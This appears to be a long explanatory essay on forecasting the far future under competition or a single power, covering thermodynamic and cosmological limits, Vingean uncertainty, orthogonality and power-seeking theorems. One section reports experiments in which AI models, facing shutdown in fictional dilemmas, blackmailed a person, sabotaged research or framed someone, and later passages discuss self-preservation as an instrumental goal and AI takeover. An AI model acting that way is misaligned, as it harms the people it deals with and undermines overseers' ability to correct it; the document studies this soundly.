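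A defensive advantage can greatly limit forecasts based on competition, even with no singleton and any number of independent colonies. In his model of a colonisation frontier, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. The first colonists to settle somewhere can therefore stay indefinitely, and what they do there depends on the few who gave up chasing the frontier. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving such people behind, and Hanson admits that their behaviour could be somewhat arbitrary. Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so Hanson can use selection to predict behaviour at the frontier in detail but can say much less about the settled space behind it.

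### A lower bound with invented numbers

Assadi combines the three conditions into a formula. If competition will decide the future whenever all three are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no probabilities, so these are invented. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government forms. Without one, there is a 70% chance that strong coordination also fails, and without either, an 80% chance that defence is not strong enough.

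| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.4 | 40% |
| Strong coordination without world government | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| Strong defensive advantage without either | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 8.4% |
| None of the three | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 33.6% |

On these numbers, the chance that competition determines the future is at least 33.6%. It could be higher, since a world government or a group of cooperating states might let competition continue anyway. Assadi would reduce the figure to allow for human extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If the chance of either happening first is 15%, the lower bound becomes 0.336 × 0.85, or about 29%.

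Assadi treats an AI takeover as a correction because he asks whether humanity will choose its future. If the question is instead whether selection will be a good guide, a takeover by one AI belongs in the table's first row, because it would also put a single power in charge.

The first row accounts for 40 of the 66.4 percentage points assigned to worlds where competition might not decide the outcome. The other 26.4 come from worlds without a world government. Some of these still count as singletons under Bostrom's definition, which includes a stable alliance of leading powers. But a treaty that covers only a few dangerous practices would not qualify, and neither would well-defended neighbours who leave each other alone. Forecasts from competition could fail in these worlds even though nobody ever gained a decisive strategic advantage.

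If a forecaster considers the three conditions equally likely, they must give each a probability of about 3.5% or less to conclude from this bound alone that competition has a 90% chance of deciding the future. Few people could defend that much confidence about politics over the next century, let alone the next million years. Dismissing the possibility that competition will decide the future also takes considerable confidence, because the bound falls below 5% only if each condition has a probability of at least 63%.

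Today's world may be a poor guide to these probabilities. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them more competitive. They can make such choices partly because they are far richer than they need to be to survive. Technology also changes so quickly that competition rarely finishes selecting the institutions that suit one level of technology before the next arrives. Both conditions could end if growth and innovation eventually stop. Forecasts from competition may therefore work better for a technologically mature civilisation in the distant future than for the decades just after superintelligence arrives.

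### Rivals can also be hard to forecast

How easy it is to forecast an outcome shaped by many agents depends on what they are competing over and how detailed the forecast is. The objection's fourth premise, that aggregate forecasts are reliable only where many independent agents shape the outcome, might suggest that forecasting is easy wherever there are many agents.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed his earlier academic work on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. In response to historians who reject this idea and say that technology merely opens a door, Dafoe argues that "military economic competition" forces us through it. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it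 or lose resources to that group.

Competition would explain why some trends last through wars and changes of government. Over the long run, transport has become faster, buildings have become taller, and the maximum energy that any civilisation can process has increased. Archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig. Sociologists who study particular inventions instead find dead ends, competing visions and no way of knowing in advance what a bicycle would look like. Dafoe thinks that these sociologists were asking different questions, and that their methods are not suited to explaining the large trends.

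People noticed the trends he cites because they lasted, so these trends probably make the past look more predictable than it was. But the distinction is useful. Competition can determine the broad path of something that helps groups win wars or make money, as long as those who refuse it are worse off. It is little help in predicting anything else. Hanson makes much the same distinction when he forecasts how fast colonists will travel but declines to guess their music, languages or kinds of minds.

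Trivedi and colleagues are more pessimistic, even about matters that affect who wins. They call an AI system solipsistic if its developers train it as though the world will not react to it. Their paper opens with an imaginary evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise on demand that does not exist. Although each system does exactly what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, and hundreds of people have nowhere to eat.

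Trivedi and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee the new equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, that arise when powerful AI systems act among others that adapt to them. One reason is that past data cannot show how people and machines will respond to a system that has never existed. People may also change their behaviour because they know someone is predicting it, and the number of possible combinations of strategies quickly becomes too large to analyse. Several equilibria are usually possible, and small details, such as when a company releases a system, may determine which one a society reaches.

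Knowing that agents will compete is not enough to predict which equilibrium they will reach. Selection can favour cooperation when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheats. Trivedi and colleagues expect arms races, exploitation, monopoly or collapse without these conditions, which they argue AI systems often lack. Two forecasters could therefore agree that competition will be fierce but disagree about whether the market will thrive or be ruined.

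The paper's argument is mainly directed at designers who hope that a sufficiently intelligent system could predict everyone's reactions to it. It applies less strongly to a forecaster who is outside the competition and wants only a rough total. The paper describes how people, institutions and algorithms adapt as uncertain in detail but "predictable in kind". Hanson's colonists are also easier to forecast than the restaurants, because speed alone determines who is at the frontier. A forecaster has no comparable measure for predicting where the competition between reservation systems will end.

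Suppose instead that one company handled every restaurant booking in the city. With no rivals competing for tables, it would have no reason to make phantom bookings. Someone who knew that the company earned a fee for each meal served could predict full restaurants with some confidence. That prediction would have been much harder on the evening with three competitors.

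## What do physical limits settle whoever is in charge?

One reply to the objection is that energy, matter, heat and the speed of light would limit a singleton just as they limit a million competing agents. Similarly, a company that handled every restaurant booking in a city could not seat more diners than the city has chairs, and a forecaster could count the chairs without knowing who owns the company or what it wants.

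### The Sun's budget for erasing bits

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) reports that experiments have since confirmed the principle's predictions. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the principle from the second law of thermodynamics in a few steps.

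A bit whose value nobody knows could be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law says that total entropy cannot fall, so something else must gain at least that much. If that something is at temperature T, it has to absorb heat equal to T times the entropy it gains:

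minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

At 300 K, a warm room, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A machine that captured all of it, and spent all of it on erasing bits at 300 K, could manage

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

This calculation does not depend on the concentration index H. Ten billion owners with equal shares of the Sun could each perform 1.3 × 10³⁷ erasures a second, which adds up to the same 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ that a single owner could perform. A forecaster can use this total to calculate a limit on population. If running one mind takes at least 10²⁰ erasures a second, a number invented for illustration, the Sun can support at most 1.3 × 10²⁷ minds, regardless of who decides how many there should be.

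According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a machine that gets rid of its heat as radiation effectively uses only three quarters of kT ln 2 per erasure, though it also loses a little energy in turning sunlight into work. Together, these corrections raise the total by about a quarter.

### What escapes the limit and what moves it

The limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can do a great deal without erasing any. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe the standard method, in which the machine keeps every intermediate result, records the answer, and then reverses its steps to return to its original state. In principle, only preparing the input and recording the output use energy. However, errors still occur, and correcting them means erasing bits. Bennett and Riedel's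 paper with Hanson adds a loss similar to friction, since each step of a realistic reversible computer produces more entropy the faster it runs. The figure of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ therefore limits how many bits anyone can erase, but nobody knows how much thinking a civilisation could do between erasures.

The limit depends on the temperature of the machine's own surface, which is the T in the formula. Each erasure takes less energy on a cooler surface, but a cooler surface also radiates much less heat per square metre (in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature), so the machine has to be larger. To radiate the Sun's whole output at 300 K, a sphere needs a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K it could erase ten times as many bits, but it would need 10,000 times the area and a radius of about 170 Earth–Sun distances. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), named after structures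 that enclose a star to collect its light, concludes that computing favours large, cool designs, but with strongly diminishing returns.

A star's matter can also yield far more energy than the star gives off as light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole through the disc around it converts 5.7% of its mass to energy. A civilisation that could use this process would get more than fifty times as much energy from the same matter. The solar figure is therefore a limit only for those who rely on sunlight, and a forecaster who uses it has to state that condition.

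### How far anyone can go

The expansion of space is accelerating, so some galaxies are already too far away for light leaving the Earth today ever to reach them. Ord calls everything this light can reach the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see.

Slower travel sharply shrinks the reachable region. A fleet that maintains a tenth of the speed of light reaches a tenth of the distance and so only a thousandth of the volume. Expeditions that must return or send back a report can go only 8.2 billion light years, half as far as light could, and that region contains about 2 billion galaxies.

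About three galaxies move out of reach every year. After a billion years of delay, 20% of the galaxies now within reach could no longer be reached. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable.

These numbers assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density, which astronomers have recently begun to doubt. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes evidence from a survey of millions of galaxies that the density may be falling. The evidence is suggestive but not yet strong. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) reports a significance of 2σ from the survey alone and around 3σ in combination with other data. Chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Uneven matter might also make constant dark energy appear to change. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities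 to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) placed 20 imaginary observers in simulated universes where dark energy was constant on average, and one of them measured a change like the one astronomers report.

If dark energy faded enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no finite limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. Ord doubts that this would bring unlimited resources, because most matter might decay before anyone arrived and the civilisation would eventually run into others. The estimate of how many galaxies are reachable could therefore be wrong by a very large factor. Forecasters would correct it by studying galaxies, which is much easier than studying a superintelligence, and the correction would apply whoever was in charge.

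### Six hours of sunlight

A civilisation might not have enough resources for the journey. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) tries to estimate how much it would need, assuming technology that breaks no known law of physics.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors, which power more mining. They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, and that it takes five years to turn mined rock into a working collector. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

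The collectors then power a launcher that fires probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down on arrival and a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build anything else a colony needs. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a 30-gram replicator, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. They also give figures for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a very cautious design from 1980.

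| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500 t replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion design. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies, at 9 × 10²⁰ joules a probe, take about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in an hour, but the collectors deliver only a third of it and the launcher wastes half of that, so launching them all takes six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg count fewer reachable galaxies than Ord, partly because they include only bright ones and partly because the expansion of space gradually slows their coasting probes.

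They consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of dust much heavier than a billionth of a gram would destroy the probe. They calculate that about 31 probes must be launched for one to survive the longest trip, and they assume 40 to be safe. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so with ten times as many dangerous grains it would be about 700 trillion.

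If the cosmology is right, nobody can go beyond Ord's radius. These launch times are an engineering estimate rather than a physical limit, but if they are even roughly right, a forecaster can't assume that a lack of energy would keep a power that controlled the solar system from expanding beyond it.

### Waiting for a reply

On 18 November 2026 the spacecraft Voyager 1, launched in 1977, became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth. It had stopped sending usable data a few days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. Engineers who try a repair have to wait two days to learn the result, and NASA expected that finding the cause could take weeks.

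The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026) gives the shorter delays in the table below, and Paul's *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth* gives the distance to the nearest star. The galaxy figure follows from the radius of about 65,000 light years that Sandberg and his co-authors use for a galaxy like ours.

| Signal | One way | With a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | just over 1 second | about 2.5 seconds |
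| Earth to the Sun | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Earth to Voyager 1 | 1 day | 2 days |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 130,000 years | 260,000 years |
| Across a supercluster of galaxies | 326 million years | 652 million years |

Messages to a distant colony are delayed even if the colony is loyal, which makes it harder for a singleton to act as one agent. Delay also limits the cool machine described earlier, because the sphere at 30 K would have a radius of almost exactly one light-day and a signal would take two days to cross it.

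### An empty bridge

Physical limits cap what a single superintelligence could do, but they don't determine how much of it the superintelligence will do. For example, the maximum number of cars a bridge can carry stays the same even if one dispatcher directs every car in the city, but that dispatcher could keep them all at home and leave the bridge empty.

Human history shows that a physical limit can be of little help in predicting actual use. Ord puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts, roughly one part in 30 trillion of the Sun's output. The Sun's output has always limited how much sunlight people could use, but nobody could have forecast demand for coal from that limit.

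A singleton has no rivals to push it towards its physical limits, and physics itself puts only weak pressure on it. Each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, so putting off the first launch for a thousand years would lose one part in 5 million. Ord thinks that waiting even tens of millions of years could be worthwhile if the eventual voyages were slightly faster or safer. Hanson's colonists could never wait that long, because they are racing each other.

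A singleton could settle other galaxies without using their resources. Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives for expansion, including a dominant group's wish to stop dissidents from escaping. Such a group could send "police probes" to most of the universe and leave every galaxy otherwise as it was. To predict that a singleton will use what it can reach, a forecaster has to add a claim about its goals. Many different goals may favour gathering resources, but a forecaster can't infer that from physical limits such as the Sun's output.

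### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković arrived at a strange forecast while trying to explain why we see no aliens. They treated advanced civilisations as singletons, and assumed that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and that computation is a good measure of what resources are worth.

Given Landauer's formula, it seems better to delay computation until the universe is colder. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills all of space, is now at 2.7 K. It cools as space expands and will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K after about 1.4 trillion years. If a computer has to dump its heat into this background, a joule used then will erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth alone could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

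So a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should collect its matter, leave some machines on guard and go to sleep. The paper calls this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers. Even after waking, the civilisation might use very little power. In the version the paper describes as more realistic, it starts computing at 10⁻⁸ K, where quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, and runs a supercluster on about 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large power station.

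The background temperature never reaches absolute zero, so the total number of bit erasures is finite however long anyone waits. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* similarly concludes that no civilisation can last forever in a universe with constant dark energy. This is another limit that applies whether there is one agent or many.

Whether the civilisation waits depends on its preferences as well as on physics. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years equals growth of about one part in 20 billion a year, so a civilisation that discounts the future more steeply would rather use its energy now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an advanced civilisation could pause its minds, so the wait would feel like an instant. They also mention that civilisations with modest goals could meet those goals at home.

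### Other places to put the heat

Bennett and colleagues accept the goal but reject waiting as the way to reach it. They report that Sandberg agreed with their summary of his argument. They find that the argument assumes, without saying so, that a computer can get rid of its entropy only by sending it into the background radiation. The present universe contains many things at different temperatures, and these can absorb entropy too.

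An engine running between two tanks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder tank. If each tank needs one joule to warm by one degree, the engine can run until both are at 250 K. By then the entropy of the tanks has risen by ln(250² / (400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin, enough to erase about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of outer space does not enter into the calculation, so a civilisation that waited a trillion years to use the same two tanks could erase the same number of bits.

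Bennett and colleagues state the general rule in terms of negentropy, the amount of entropy a system can still absorb before reaching equilibrium. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any time. Waiting for a colder background helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference and other imbalance within it. Until then, the cooling background is an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including parts that would otherwise be useless.

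The correction seems right about the thermodynamics. The original argument depends on a store of energy that can do a huge amount of work but absorb almost no entropy, and ordinary matter does not behave that way. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about the very distant future, when there may be too little radiation left to carry heat away quickly and no insulation may be good enough.

Both papers accept Landauer's principle and consider an agent that wants as many erasures as possible, but one predicts that the agent will sleep for a trillion years and the other finds no reason for it to wait. A small mistake about the best way to reach a physical limit can therefore reverse a forecast of what an agent will do before it gets there, even if the forecaster knows exactly what the agent wants.

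### The most there can be, and the soonest

Physical limits are most useful for ruling out forecasts that extrapolate a trend. Hanson thinks economic output might one day double every month. If energy use doubled at the same rate, starting from today's 12 trillion watts, it would match the Sun's total power output after 45 doublings, or less than four years. By then, a probe launched at the start would not have reached the nearest other star, even at the speed of light. Economic output could grow for longer if each unit of it needed less energy, but energy use could not keep doubling on sunlight under either a dictatorship or a free market.

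The speed of light also sets the earliest dates by which anyone could reach distant places. Nobody on Earth can affect anything at Proxima Centauri in less than 4.2 years, and Ord's figures imply that reaching half of the affectable galaxies would take around 30 billion years even at light speed. A forecaster can be confident of such dates without knowing whether anyone will ever set out.

Physical limits don't settle what the energy is used for. The Sun's 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second could support a vast population, one enormous mind, or a calculation that nobody experiences. A singleton might also leave nearly all of the energy unused. If it wanted only for ten billion people to live comfortably on Earth, and gave them as much power as the sunlight that falls on the planet, each person would have about 20 million watts, more than 10,000 times today's average. A forecast that the singleton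 would use the Sun's whole output would then be too high by a factor of about two billion.

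## What can be predicted from an agent's goals without predicting its moves?

Even if the objection's fifth premise is true and nobody can predict a singleton's choices, people can often predict where an agent's choices will lead. A singleton that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a use for every star it could reach, while one that only wanted ten billion people to live comfortably would not. Anyone who knew which goal the singleton had could roughly forecast its energy use without understanding its machines.

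Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would name whichever looked best to him, no matter whose turn it was. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only how he expects the game to end. He expects it to reach one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

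Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, and he doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but he is confident that they will arrive. An astronomer predicting where Mars will be in ten years has to start from the planets' present positions and work forwards, but Yudkowsky can skip the intermediate steps because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

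A player can't fully predict the moves of a stronger one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by copying it. As a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vinge. If chess is a good guide, his opaque wall hides a superintelligence's moves but not necessarily their result.

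One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that you can work out where a pinball will finish from the chances of each bounce, but the same method fails for Kasparov's chess games. A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *expected creative surprises* shows why. An imaginary player picks its moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. It plays much worse than Kasparov and sometimes makes dreadful moves. Yudkowsky's confidence that Kasparov will win must therefore come from knowing that Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win, not from guesses about what those moves will be.

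Knowing that Kasparov will win a chess game is very little help in predicting how many pawns will be left on the board. The totals that interest a long-range forecaster, such as the number of minds or the energy they use, may be just as hard to predict, because a singleton's goal might not include them. The forecaster then needs some idea of the goal and a reason to think that pursuing it would affect those totals.

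### Three ways to learn about a goal

A forecaster can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent system could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

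Bostrom nevertheless thinks prediction is possible, and describes three ways to do it. If the designers can give a system a stable goal of their choosing, a forecaster can study the designers to predict that goal, even before the system exists. If engineers copy a mind from a human template, as with Hanson's ems, it may inherit the template's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And some means, such as acquiring resources, are useful enough that a forecaster can expect an intelligent agent to pursue them whatever its goal.

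A brain emulation would inherit one person's motives, which a forecaster could learn about by getting to know that person. Developers first train today's language models on the writing of millions of people, including kind people, swindlers and novelists who write about murderous computers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this stage. A forecaster therefore also has to know which of those motivations later training will bring out.

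### How firmly does training fix a goal?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of Anthropic's Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him.

Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, without the email accounts and other tools in the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

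They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
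| A larger set of those | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the tests least, since the user had the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that imitated the tests, and it also led to better results in a broader automated audit. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who had seen only the blackmail results would have been far too confident in Sonnet 4.5.

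Earlier stages of training also matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on earlier. Designers can therefore influence how a model applies its final training to new cases, but an outsider who sees only that last stage could easily misjudge the result.

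Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking a model's goals by reading its reasoning is also becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

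Selection may also shape goals before any singleton exists. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Some goals of a system that eventually has no competitors might come from competition between traits during its training, and its designers may not have intended them.

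A system that gained control of the world would be in a situation unlike anything in its training, so how well training carries over to new situations matters most. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over surprisingly well from conversations to actions. But the tests covered only a few kinds of misbehaviour, by models with very little power. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions by Claude Opus 4.5, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved. For now, knowing what the designers want justifies only a weak forecast of what a singleton would do.

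### Which means still matter without rivals?

A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can still reason about these widely useful means, called convergent instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed a list of them in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

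Some of the reasons for pursuing these means involve other agents, and would disappear in a world with one power. For example, countries keep missiles to deter attacks by other countries, but a singleton has nobody to deter. Bostrom notes that a singleton also wouldn't need to develop technology just to keep up in an arms race. It might still want defences in case of a rebellion, or because it suspects that another superintelligence exists somewhere in space. He admits that we don't yet understand the strategic reasoning this suspicion would require.

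An agent with plans for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it survives, and even if it has no enemies, an asteroid or equipment failure could destroy it. But Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals is in a sense more fundamental than preserving any particular body. An AI can move to another computer or make an exact copy of itself, and as long as the copy has the same goals, it may not matter to the AI if the original machine is scrapped.

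An agent whose goals change will probably stop working towards its current ones, so it has a reason to keep them. This reason seems stronger for an agent without rivals. Bostrom lists four exceptions, two of which depend on other agents. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it and make deals with it, or it might change its goals because others care what they are. A singleton has no equals to make deals with and could ignore everyone else's opinion. The third exception is an agent that wants to become a different kind of agent, for example a more compassionate one. The fourth is an agent that changes its goals because complicated ones take up too much storage, which would be a trivial concern for an agent with a whole planet's computers.

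An agent has the most reason to increase its intelligence before it becomes a singleton. Bostrom expects an agent with fairly unbounded goals to value greater intelligence very highly if it could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. After that, more intelligence is useful only if it helps the agent carry out its plans. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A singleton with a simple goal and no enemies might also have more intelligence than it needs.

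Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, with or without competitors. Bostrom thinks a singleton would probably develop advanced manufacturing and spacecraft that can copy themselves. But a singleton such as a world government might avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier, or weapons that could do enormous damage if the government collapsed. So a forecaster can expect a singleton to become good at making things, but not necessarily to develop every technology that rival states would.

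Resources matter most to an aggregate forecast, because they determine how much of the universe a singleton would use. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal by providing more computing power, more living beings, or backups and defences. Bostrom therefore calls it entirely unwarranted to assume that a superintelligence would stop at a modest amount just because it lacked the social motives, such as status, that often lead people to accumulate wealth. Expansion would also take few resources to start, since one self-copying probe could be enough. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant stars to power computers that worked out how to run the planet better, or to build stronger defences around it.

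Bostrom extends the argument to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly and keep gathering resources to make its checks more reliable. Each check would bring less benefit than the last, but a maximizer with no better use for its resources would continue. He also argues that impatience would not stop an expansion. If an agent discounts the future at a fixed rate, the resources gained from a probe launched in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources needed to launch it.

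The paperclip example works only if nothing outweighs a minute benefit. Suppose one more galaxy of computers would raise the agent's confidence in its count from 99.9999999% to 99.99999999%. If the agent also very slightly preferred to leave galaxies as they are, it would stop there. The argument is much more convincing for digits of pi, because an agent that wants as many digits as possible could use the last galaxy as productively as the first.

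Rivals can prevent expansion as well as drive it. Bostrom notes that a late starter may find that its competitors have already taken everything within reach. A singleton would have no such obstacle, but it would also have no reason to hurry, so these arguments suggest that it would expand, but not when. Its methods also remain uncertain, because a superintelligence could think of plans that would never occur to us and might even exploit undiscovered physics.

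### One ending or three

A small decision tree shows how most goals can favour the same means. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to ending A, or stay on and later choose between endings B, C and D. We draw its goal at random by assigning each ending a value between 0 and 1, independently and uniformly. The agent chooses the ending with the highest value. Each of the four endings is equally likely to be the best, so the agent switches itself off under 25% of goals and stays on under 75%.

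The result doesn't depend on the values being equally likely. Any goal that favours switching off puts A first, and swapping A's value with that of B, C or D gives three rearranged goals that favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, generalizes this reasoning to Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent moving between states one step at a time. It proves that if a larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one, most goals make it best to keep the larger set available. In the paper, power is roughly how well an agent could do from its present state, averaged over possible goals.

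The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and perfectly optimal choices. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the last two assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and proved similar results for many imperfect decision-makers, as long as changing the agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. Both papers count possible goals, but training might produce some goals far more often than others. The table shows how much it matters how goals are drawn, both in the small tree and in a larger one with a million possible endings after staying on.

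| How we draw the goal | Stays on: 3 endings | Stays on: a million endings |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random value for each ending | 75% | almost 100% |
| One random value for being off and one for being on | 50% | 50% |
| Separate values, plus a bonus of 0.5 for being off | 27% | 50% |
| Each ending has a 90% chance of being good enough | 10% | 10% |
| Each ending has a 10% chance of being good enough | 24% | 90% |

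The last two rows describe satiable goals, which an agent can satisfy completely. The agent in these rows switches itself off if A is acceptable or if no ending is, and stays on only if A is unacceptable but another ending is acceptable. If it chose at random among acceptable endings, it would stay on 75% of the time in the small tree, as in the top row. So whether an easily satisfied singleton would keep its options open may depend on something as minor as how it breaks ties.

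The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied the same problem with decision theory. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of his paper, observes that Bostrom is humble about a superintelligence's goals but not about its means, and introduces Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we don't know. The published version, *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds that even if Sia's desires were random, her choices would be biased in three ways: she would tend to preserve her desires, favour choices that give her more choices later, and leave less to chance. It finds no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

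The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose Sia has three options, two with known outcomes and one a coin toss between two other outcomes, and we draw all four values at random as before. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, which is very high less often than a single value is, so it is her best option only 29% of the time rather than 33%. This bias is far too small to support a confident forecast.

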